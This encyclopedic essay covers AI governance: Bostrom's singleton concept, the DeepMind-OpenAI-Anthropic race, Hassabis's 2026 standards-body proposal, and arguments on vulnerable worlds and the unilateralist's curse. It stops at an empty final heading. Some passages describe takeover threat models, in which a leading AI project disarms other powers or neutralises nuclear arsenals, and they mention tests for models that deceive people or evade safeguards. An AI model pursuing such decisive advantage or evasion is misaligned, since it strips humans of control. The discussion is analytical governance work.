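# International coordination on advanced AI, and why one careful project gave way to a race among many

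## What a singleton, a single lab and a joint project are

International coordination on advanced AI is the attempt by governments, companies and researchers to agree on who builds the most capable AI systems, how fast, and under what limits. The discussion began before such systems existed, among the few people who then took general-purpose AI seriously. Some of them expected one group to build it first and hoped that group would be careful. Others hoped for a joint international effort, or for an authority that could stop a race. As of late 2026, several companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and capable models that anyone can download come out within months of the leading ones.

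Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, requires AI to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drops the word "cognitive" and requires AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, whatever their level of expertise. It acknowledges that many people mean something much weaker. With such different definitions, one government could hold that AGI has arrived while another holds that it is years off. This matters for the draft treaty in the 2026 paper, which requires a permanent settlement within five years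 of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI exists.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. American officials have lately used the word more loosely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from November 2026, glosses "SI" as what people commonly call AI. Berkowitz (2026) covered the announcement of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Given this looser usage, the dialogue is probably best understood as being about advanced AI in general. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached by a given date, so a model can drop off the frontier without changing when more capable ones appear.

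### Bostrom's singleton

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means a set with exactly one member. He first used it in this sense in informal remarks in 2002, and developed those remarks into a definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005).

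For Bostrom, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else was strong enough to endanger it or thwart its plans. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it took over the world could be one too. A singleton need not have a ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as the single agency.

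The least familiar of Bostrom's examples is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders have a self-interested reason to join. The code could then become universal without conquest. Bostrom adds that, to count as a singleton, the code must prescribe enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, which a universal rule of good manners would not do.

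The examples all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, so Bostrom treats world government as only one type of singleton among many. The EA Forum's topic entry on the concept describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. Singletons can still vary a great deal. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where people pursue their own disparate ends, and he imagines a machine that maintains a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, includes the possibility that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power and still fit the definition. Calling something a singleton does not imply approval. Bostrom thought that a good singleton could end arms races, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at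 once.

Under the definition in the 2005 note, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay close enough to interfere with it. By the same reasoning, an agency that commanded every American AI developer would not be a singleton while China had capable developers of its own. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he judged more likely true than not. He extrapolated from the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and multinational bodies, though he allowed that wider use of cryptography might make centralised versions harder to form. The hypothesis sets no date, so a world of rivals in 2026 is little or no evidence against it.

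### Who rules, who builds, and whether the builders coordinate

The word "singleton" has since also come to mean a single team of builders. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind quotes him as writing that the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis thought a "singleton" scenario offered the best shot at safe AI. Hassabis pictured a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre. Such a team could work in a world of two hundred sovereign states without any of them losing its independence.

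Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether a single agency stands above everyone else or several powers remain that can resist each other. The second is how many projects are at the frontier. The third is whether the builders, or the governments behind them, coordinate, meaning that they actually limit what they do by agreement. Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open.

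The term "singleton" describes how the world is ruled, not how many projects build AI. A world republic that licensed twenty competing AI companies would still be a singleton.

In a single-lab outcome, one organisation develops AGI first and no rival is close behind. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of AGI Corp, a company with shareholders all over the world. Friendly governments subsidise it and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and it buys some of those competitors. This scenario does not require a single ruler of the world. AGI Corp remains subject to the law of the country where it is domiciled, which can block a product release or halt its work on more advanced models until it meets safety standards. Bostrom also describes a version with many AGI companies, which he considers closer to the present, and declines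 to say which version is better.

A joint project is AGI development that several governments own or oversee together. Forethought's 2026 proposal uses nearly the same definition, requiring the governments of multiple countries to sponsor the project and meaningfully oversee it. The usual models are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite communications network. A joint project can have competitors. Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik, and that several states put up satellite systems of their own. He argues that a CERN for AI would likewise leave companies and national programmes in place unless every capable state also bound itself not to compete and to stop companies on its territory from competing.

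Putting all of one country's work into a single project does not remove rivals either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a project under one government and recommends that it include a geopolitics division to track adversaries' progress in AI and prepare for when an adversary builds AGI. Such a project is centralised but not joint, because one state is in charge, and the proposal assumes that someone else is also building AGI.

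In a multipolar race, several independent developers or states each hurry to reach more capable AI before the others. A situation can be multipolar without being a race, for example if five companies agreed not to go beyond some level of capability and kept to the agreement.

### Where the distinctions get difficult

If only one company can build AGI but its government can shut it down, the company does not rule, because it cannot prevent a threat to its own existence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is for this reason the least likely kind of AGI developer to become a de facto world government. The state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the company's growing strength becomes clear.

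Events of June 2026 give some idea of the balance of power between a government and a lab, although the lab, Anthropic, had competitors. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to cut off every foreign national, including those inside the United States and on its own staff, from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls and that the shutdown came late the same day. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, DW reported. Anthropic complied within hours, but the directive restricted access and did not order a halt to training, so it does not show that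 Washington could stop a sole developer from developing AI.

A government that controls the world's only AGI company becomes a singleton only if no other state can stand up to it, and it may still face rivals that can hurt it. Bostrom's 2025 paper includes a mechanism that would divide even control of the company. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centres at intervals. If too few messages arrived, the machines would stop. With a suitable threshold, no country could halt the company alone, but two-thirds of them together could. The world would then have one AGI builder, subject to a coalition's veto, without having a singleton.

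The opposite case is a treaty so well enforced that it amounts to a singleton, though dozens of labs exist and none dominates. Bostrom's example of a moral code shows that this is possible in principle, because a singleton needs neither a capital city nor a leading project. Whether a given treaty would qualify depends on both powers in his definition. An agreement that only caps the size of AI training runs could not protect its own supremacy if a major state could withdraw and survive the consequences. It would then be an ordinary treaty that happened to be working. If withdrawal were hopeless, the agreement would have that power, but it would still control only one feature of the world, leaving taxes and borders to the states. It seems fair to call such a regime a singleton for AI and something less in general, although Bostrom's definition has no such category. His example of an almost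 undetectable machine does not settle the matter, because that machine could control far more than it does.

If two great powers admit each other's inspectors to their data centres, they are coordinating as rivals. The arrangement is not a singleton, because there are two agencies at the top and either can send the inspectors home. It is not a joint project either, because each side builds its own systems. If the inspectors are there to confirm a limit on capability that both sides accept, the race has stopped, at least between those two. If each side only learns how far the other has got, the news might well make both hurry.

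Relations between Washington and Beijing are some way short of this. *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, in Mint, lists the aims of the new dialogue as the American Treasury Secretary described them in November 2026: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and opening a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. The list does not include inspection. The Secretary also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

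The last case is a company far ahead of all competitors in a world of nuclear-armed states. Here it is hardest to separate who builds AI from who rules, because a large enough lead in building it might decide who rules. In Forethought's examples, if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project might raise its own army, disarm the other powers without bloodshed and block anyone else from following. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevent all rivals from catching up or resisting. Forethought calls these examples speculative and says they hold unless other actors check the project quickly. The host government might seize the company. Foreign governments might threaten war, or withhold components essential for making chips, until they received the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let them run it.

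As long as other states keep nuclear arsenals that the company's systems cannot disable, those states can threaten its existence, and the world has a single-lab outcome with many powers. If the systems could disable the arsenals, or persuade their owners not to use them, the company would be well on its way to becoming a singleton. Much therefore depends on whether governments act before the company's lead grows that large, and they may not know when they need to act.

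By these definitions, the world of late 2026 has many powers, many builders and rather little coordination. Bostrom observed in mid-2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AGI effort, and that no national government did either, as far as anyone publicly knew. People who thought about advanced AI early had different hopes: a single careful lab, a project owned jointly by governments, or a good singleton. None of these has come about so far.

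## The hope for one careful builder, and how it was lost between 2010 and 2026

The single careful lab came closest of these hopes to having a real organisation behind it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few investors or academics took that aim seriously. Mallaby (2026) tells the company's history in *The Infinity Machine*, with unusual access to Hassabis. The two spoke for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book's account of who wronged whom therefore relies on Hassabis's memory, and his rivals would probably tell parts of it differently.

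### A secluded team that someone else had to pay for

Hassabis hoped to bring the best developers together in one secluded group of scientists and so keep the risks of powerful AI manageable. Mallaby likens the idea to the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory in New Mexico and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, where a gifted boy is trained for a decisive encounter with an alien species. The *Book review* quotes him as saying that the idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it sounds more like a recurring ambition than a worked-out plan.

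People hoped for one careful builder because a team with no rival close behind can delay for a year to check its work, which a team with a rival six months behind may feel unable to do. But the plan only helps if nearly everyone able to build AGI joins the team or doesn't compete with it, and if whoever pays for the computers leaves the scientists in charge.

Money was an early problem for DeepMind. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel invested in 2010, partly because the bet was so contrarian. By late 2012 he was unwilling to put in more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to call DeepMind mainstream at that date, but if Thiel was even partly right, it was already losing its chance to work unnoticed.

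Three buyers then showed interest. Facebook offered the most, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, the processing power needed to train AI. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) gives the price reported at the time as $650 million.

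DeepMind's founders got Google to agree not to put their technology to military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that a separate agreement placed control of any AGI that DeepMind built with such a board. On paper, Google could therefore own DeepMind without controlling its AGI, but whether that arrangement would hold depended on Google.

### SpaceX and the second "Manhattan Project"

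DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests, who included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, heard about DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, announced a rival non-profit laboratory called OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis believed that Musk and Hoffman had come as trusted guests and then used what they learned to betray him.

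Emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015, nearly three months before the SpaceX meeting, to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The meeting therefore did not give Altman the idea, though it may have hardened Musk's resolve or given him useful information.

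Altman's proposal also closely resembles Hassabis's. Altman wanted to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field to one project, with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit. At OpenAI's launch, Musk argued publicly that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, but the founders were less committed to spreading it in private. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

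The emails show two groups that each wanted a trustworthy team to build AGI first and doubted that the other was that team. A month after agreeing with Sutskever, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news. By September 2017, Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman had a similar suspicion of Musk, who was negotiating with his co-founders over a for-profit arm and wanted control of it. Sutskever answered for both of them that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

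Ego played a part, and the reviewer blames the failure of the single team largely on the egos that AI attracted. Mallaby writes that Musk, still bitter over his failed bid, wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. But Musk also had an older quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had told him at a party that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. If Page meant it, someone could reasonably object to his company building AGI for reasons other than vanity. Sutskever's objection to Musk was of the same kind. A plan for a single builder needs stronger assurance than the builder's good intentions, and none of the candidates could offer the others anything more.

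### Two promises not to race

Once there were at least two serious laboratories, researchers tried to keep competition from compromising safety. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles. One of them, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed. The principle presupposes several teams and calls for cooperation on safety standards, leaving the teams free to compete on everything else. Nobody enforced the principles or defined what would count as cutting a corner.

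OpenAI went further in its Charter of April 2018, saying that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared a late race towards AGI with no time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

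This is the closest any leading company has come to promising Hassabis's single team in writing. OpenAI in effect said it would give up its own ambition if a good enough project was about to succeed. But the promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is likely to succeed. OpenAI also didn't say what should happen if three projects approach AGI at once, leaving no single leader to assist.

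OpenAI kept the Charter when it converted into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. By one rival's estimate, the suggested trigger has come close to being met. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis in October 2026 expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. His definition is if anything more demanding than OpenAI's, since it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. His forecast was not about Google in particular, so it doesn't strictly trigger the clause. But if OpenAI's leaders believed something similar about Google or Anthropic, they would have to either assist that competitor or explain why it was not safety-conscious enough.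 They have publicly done neither, and it seems fair to regard the clause as dormant.

### Google keeps DeepMind, and OpenAI splits

The secluded team also needed a backer who would leave the scientists in charge. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get Google to agree to this, under the code name Project Mario. The *Book review* describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who comes across as a bit short-sighted about AI's potential. Google's founders understood it better but were no longer active enough in the company to offset him. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, but in the reviewer's judgment he lacked the political skill to get his way.

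Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. The founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI that powerful. This was a lot to ask of Google, which had paid for the laboratory and its computers for seven years and was being asked to keep paying after giving up control.

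The fate of the ban on military use suggests that the conditions of DeepMind's sale offered little protection without independence. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google made a deal in April 2026 allowing the Pentagon to use its technology, and that several employees have publicly said they resigned over it. The people who sold DeepMind on the understanding that this would not happen were unable to prevent it.

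OpenAI ran into the same difficulty. It had started as a non-profit so that it would not need to make money, but by 2019 it wanted far more compute than donors would pay for. It created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. The reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both managed, with difficulty, to raise enough money without selling themselves outright, so perhaps DeepMind could have stayed independent in 2014. But a laboratory that relies on a much larger company for its computers is only partly independent.

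In 2021 a group led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over disagreements about its direction. They too saw themselves as the more careful builders. OpenAI, founded to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, now had a competitor of its own, for much the same reason that it had become a competitor to DeepMind.

### ChatGPT and the end of cautious releases

Even with three or more laboratories at work, companies in 2022 still seemed fairly careful about what they released. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Google had shown its chatbot only to limited groups.

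OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to the *Book review*, it did so rather hastily, because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product it had built. If so, a rumour was enough to make OpenAI rush to beat a competitor that was deliberately holding back, because neither company knew what the other intended.

ChatGPT was immediately popular with the public, and according to Mallaby, the incentives to proceed gradually then disappeared. A laboratory that held back a finished chatbot had lost little while nobody knew whether people would want one, but now it lost users and revenue to whoever released one first. Google announced its own public chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

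In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. Google announced that combining the talent into "one focused team" would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis finally had a large part of the field's talent on one team, with ample compute. But the team's purpose was to catch up with a competitor, and part of its job was to develop AI for Google's products.

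DeepMind had to catch up partly because of its own choices. It had a five-year head start on OpenAI, but around 2019 it underestimated how much AI systems would improve simply from more data and compute. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as brute force without intelligence. That one misjudgment lost DeepMind its lead, and it fell behind for a while. A single careful builder has to stay ahead throughout development, which means guessing right about the technology every time.

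### What Hassabis asked for in 2026

By 2026 Hassabis no longer expected to be the only builder, but he had not quite given up on the idea of a secluded team. At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the rest of his answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed that, as AGI approached, the best minds in the world would take the final steps together in an international equivalent of CERN and would bring in philosophers, economists and social scientists.

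Wright commented that this is easy to say, since nobody expects all the other players to agree. Hassabis does seem to deserve little personal credit for it, because he gave up nothing by saying it. But it still matters if the head of a leading laboratory would accept a deal that someone else arranged. Hassabis also acknowledged that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

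In June the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that Hassabis was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, in what he called the most ferocious competitive environment in history. A month later he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision.

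The body would set benchmarks and keep them up to date. Any model that scored above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, these laboratories would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts by a model to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Models from start-ups and universities that scored below the thresholds would be exempt.

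Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories before he published his proposal, and that he hoped the watchdog would be working before the end of the year. He wanted independent experts to hold a majority on its board. He told Axios that the June export controls on Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Altman called the proposal thoughtful, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Amodei had already proposed a stricter agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

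Hassabis had once wanted a secluded research centre in place of competition, but he was now asking for a body to oversee the competing companies. This plan is far easier to adopt, since no company has to close or merge and most of its initial measures are voluntary. Its weak point is foreign participation. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* objects that foreign companies have little reason to submit to an American body except to keep access to the American market, and notes that China had just called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

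Access to the American market matters a great deal to a company that sells there, but much less to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking capabilities, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, his standards body would have the most trouble with some of the models that worry him most. He presents it as a first step towards shared international standards, and it probably makes more sense as a first step than as a solution.

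Since 5 August 2026, Hassabis has been Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind and reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on how AGI turns out for the world. In the same announcement, Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its AI work, and Hassabis wrote that Google had all the ingredients to lead and that he firmly believed it would.

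Before the change, the reviewer had argued that Hassabis could not be both a great scientist and the pivotal person in AI's arrival, because the pivotal role is a full-time job. Hassabis now has more time for that role, but he has also handed over daily control of the one frontier laboratory he could have slowed down himself, and its researchers have been leaving for rivals. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, ETV Bharat reports, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, went to Anthropic.

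In Dublin in October, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He added that the world would eventually need an international framework, according to the same paper's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He also said that month that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", a remark The Free Press Journal sees as in tension with his warnings. The remark is at least consistent with the July plan, which begins with voluntary tests and makes them compulsory only once they work, but two or three years is a short time to carry out a plan in stages.

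### Distrust, money or China

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but his reviewer isn't convinced. They disagree partly about when the race began. Distrust between a few people explains the events of 2015 well. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, Musk had lost his bid for DeepMind, and within months there was a second laboratory, OpenAI. Rivalry with China played no visible part, and neither did consumer revenue, since there was hardly anything to sell.

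Personal distrust can't be the whole explanation. Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory in December 2013 and was also trying to buy DeepMind, and Google already had Google Brain. The field was visible, its researchers could change employers whenever they liked, and large companies had begun to bid for them. Even if Musk and Hassabis had stayed friends, all of these companies would have had to lose interest for there to be only one serious AGI project in 2020, and that is hard to imagine. In this limited sense Mallaby is probably right.

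How fast and how recklessly the builders would compete was much less settled. Commercial reward matters most in explaining this. Three rival laboratories existed before ChatGPT, but companies held models back until its success made waiting expensive. By August 2026 Google's Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Some company would surely have discovered this demand eventually, but it happened in November 2022 because of a false rumour, and another year or two of caution would have been valuable.

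Mallaby writes that the rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop the race inside America. The reviewer thinks this is wrong, though he isn't sure whether it is Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. He argues that much of the book shows Altman and Musk setting off a race for reasons unrelated to China, and that nuclear treaties have worked between countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are. He suspects that people who invoke China are rationalising a competition they want for less noble reasons.

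He seems clearly right about the origins. His treaty argument is weaker, since it shows that rivals can cooperate but gives little evidence of how likely these two are to do so over software. The charge of rationalisation is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared China would behave much like one that merely wanted to win. Even if competition with China did not start the race, it may still keep it going. In 2015 an agreement among perhaps a dozen people, several of whom sat in the same room at SpaceX, might have kept most of the leading researchers together for some years. By 2026 an agreement among all the American laboratories would still leave out capable Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, so American companies can now cite China with more justification than they had when they began.

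## The argument for a single decision-maker, and the objections

An agreement among the American laboratories would leave out the Chinese ones, and even one among all of today's laboratories would leave out any that start later. A singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, would cover everyone. This is the idea's main attraction, and it helps explain why people worried about AI have taken it seriously despite the obvious danger of tyranny.

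The argument is roughly that some problems are too hard for a world with many independent powers at the top, and that advanced AI creates such problems or makes existing ones worse. It also claims that a singleton could solve them, and that people can get to a good singleton at acceptable risk. The claim about acceptable risk is by far the weakest, and Bostrom does not assert it in either of the papers where he makes most of the case.

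### Problems that many powers may be unable to solve

Arms races are the most familiar example. Two states may both prefer neither of them arming to both arming, yet each arms because it fears being the only one without weapons. This is expensive even if war never comes. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites an estimate that the United States alone spent 9.3 trillion dollars, at 2018 prices, on the nuclear arms race.

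In his earlier note on singletons, Bostrom also describes a race to settle space. A settler who stops to use resources sensibly may lose territory to one who burns them to go faster. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, the race would burn up the resources the settlers were competing for. He also worries about evolution, because it may not favour what people value. If people could copy minds cheaply, minds that used all their resources to copy themselves might come to outnumber those that also cared about friendship or music. No group could prevent this just by abstaining. A singleton could change which minds do well, for example by limiting copying.

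It is less clear that only a singleton could deal with such problems. Bostrom says only that they may be unsolvable otherwise, and he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with ozone depletion. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and he gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit. But decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although all sides accepted that the danger was real. The Montreal Protocol was probably easier because no government thought that giving up a refrigerant would leave it at a rival's mercy. Independent powers can evidently solve some global problems, but they are least reliable when they think their survival is at stake. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will therefore treat it more like nuclear weapons than like refrigerants.

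### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no one could put it back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions a few hundred probably do, and they might be enough to destroy civilisation.

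Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, as he defines it, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts more than a decade.

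A race to build superintelligence could be dangerous even without such people. Competition might force a leading developer to choose between launching its system before it was safe and letting someone more reckless take the lead. Bostrom classes this with other dangers in which powerful actors have strong incentives to do something that could devastate civilisation, and compares it to the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom thinks that if they had shown a 1% chance, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first.

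Hanson is sceptical. In his reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that people will reason badly about policy if they start from unlikely but extreme scenarios, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

The request for data is fair, and a few hacking incidents by AI agents in 2026 are not a data series. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. Hanson's objection is weaker against the argument about races, which depends on what a few powerful developers have reason to do and doesn't rely on a trend of this kind.

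### How more actors mean more mistakes

Many actors can do worse than one even if they aren't competing and all want the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each considers whether this would be a good idea. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic nation decides in favour, and its decision lowers the average temperature for everyone by almost one degree.

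The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointing out that the winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In the simplest case, n actors can each take the same harmful step, and each has an independent probability p of mistakenly deciding to take it. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

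1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the chance that someone is wrong is 5% with a single actor, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. The chance rises with the number of actors, even though none of them is more reckless than before.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the actors' errors. Each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Good initiatives don't have this problem, because a few overly timid actors hardly matter as long as somebody acts.

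This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. AI laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistake at the same time. If their errors matched perfectly, twenty laboratories would be no more likely to take the harmful step than one, and the figure would stay at 5%. Laboratories also watch each other. One that sees the other nineteen hold back might suspect that it has missed something, which would lower its p, or fear that one of them is about to move, which would raise it.

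The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of the paper's examples, changed his mind because of this kind of fear. He realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. More actors mean more opportunities for such fears, so the formula can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

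A singleton would also make mistakes. If it faced twenty decisions of this kind, with a 5% chance of error each time, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. Twenty independent actors facing the same twenty decisions would almost certainly make at least one error between them, so the singleton is still the safer choice if its judgment is as good as theirs. But the calculation gives no reason to think it would be. On a single decision, a singleton with more than a 64% chance of choosing wrongly would be more likely to make an error than a group of twenty actors with a 5% chance each.

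### What norms and treaties could do instead

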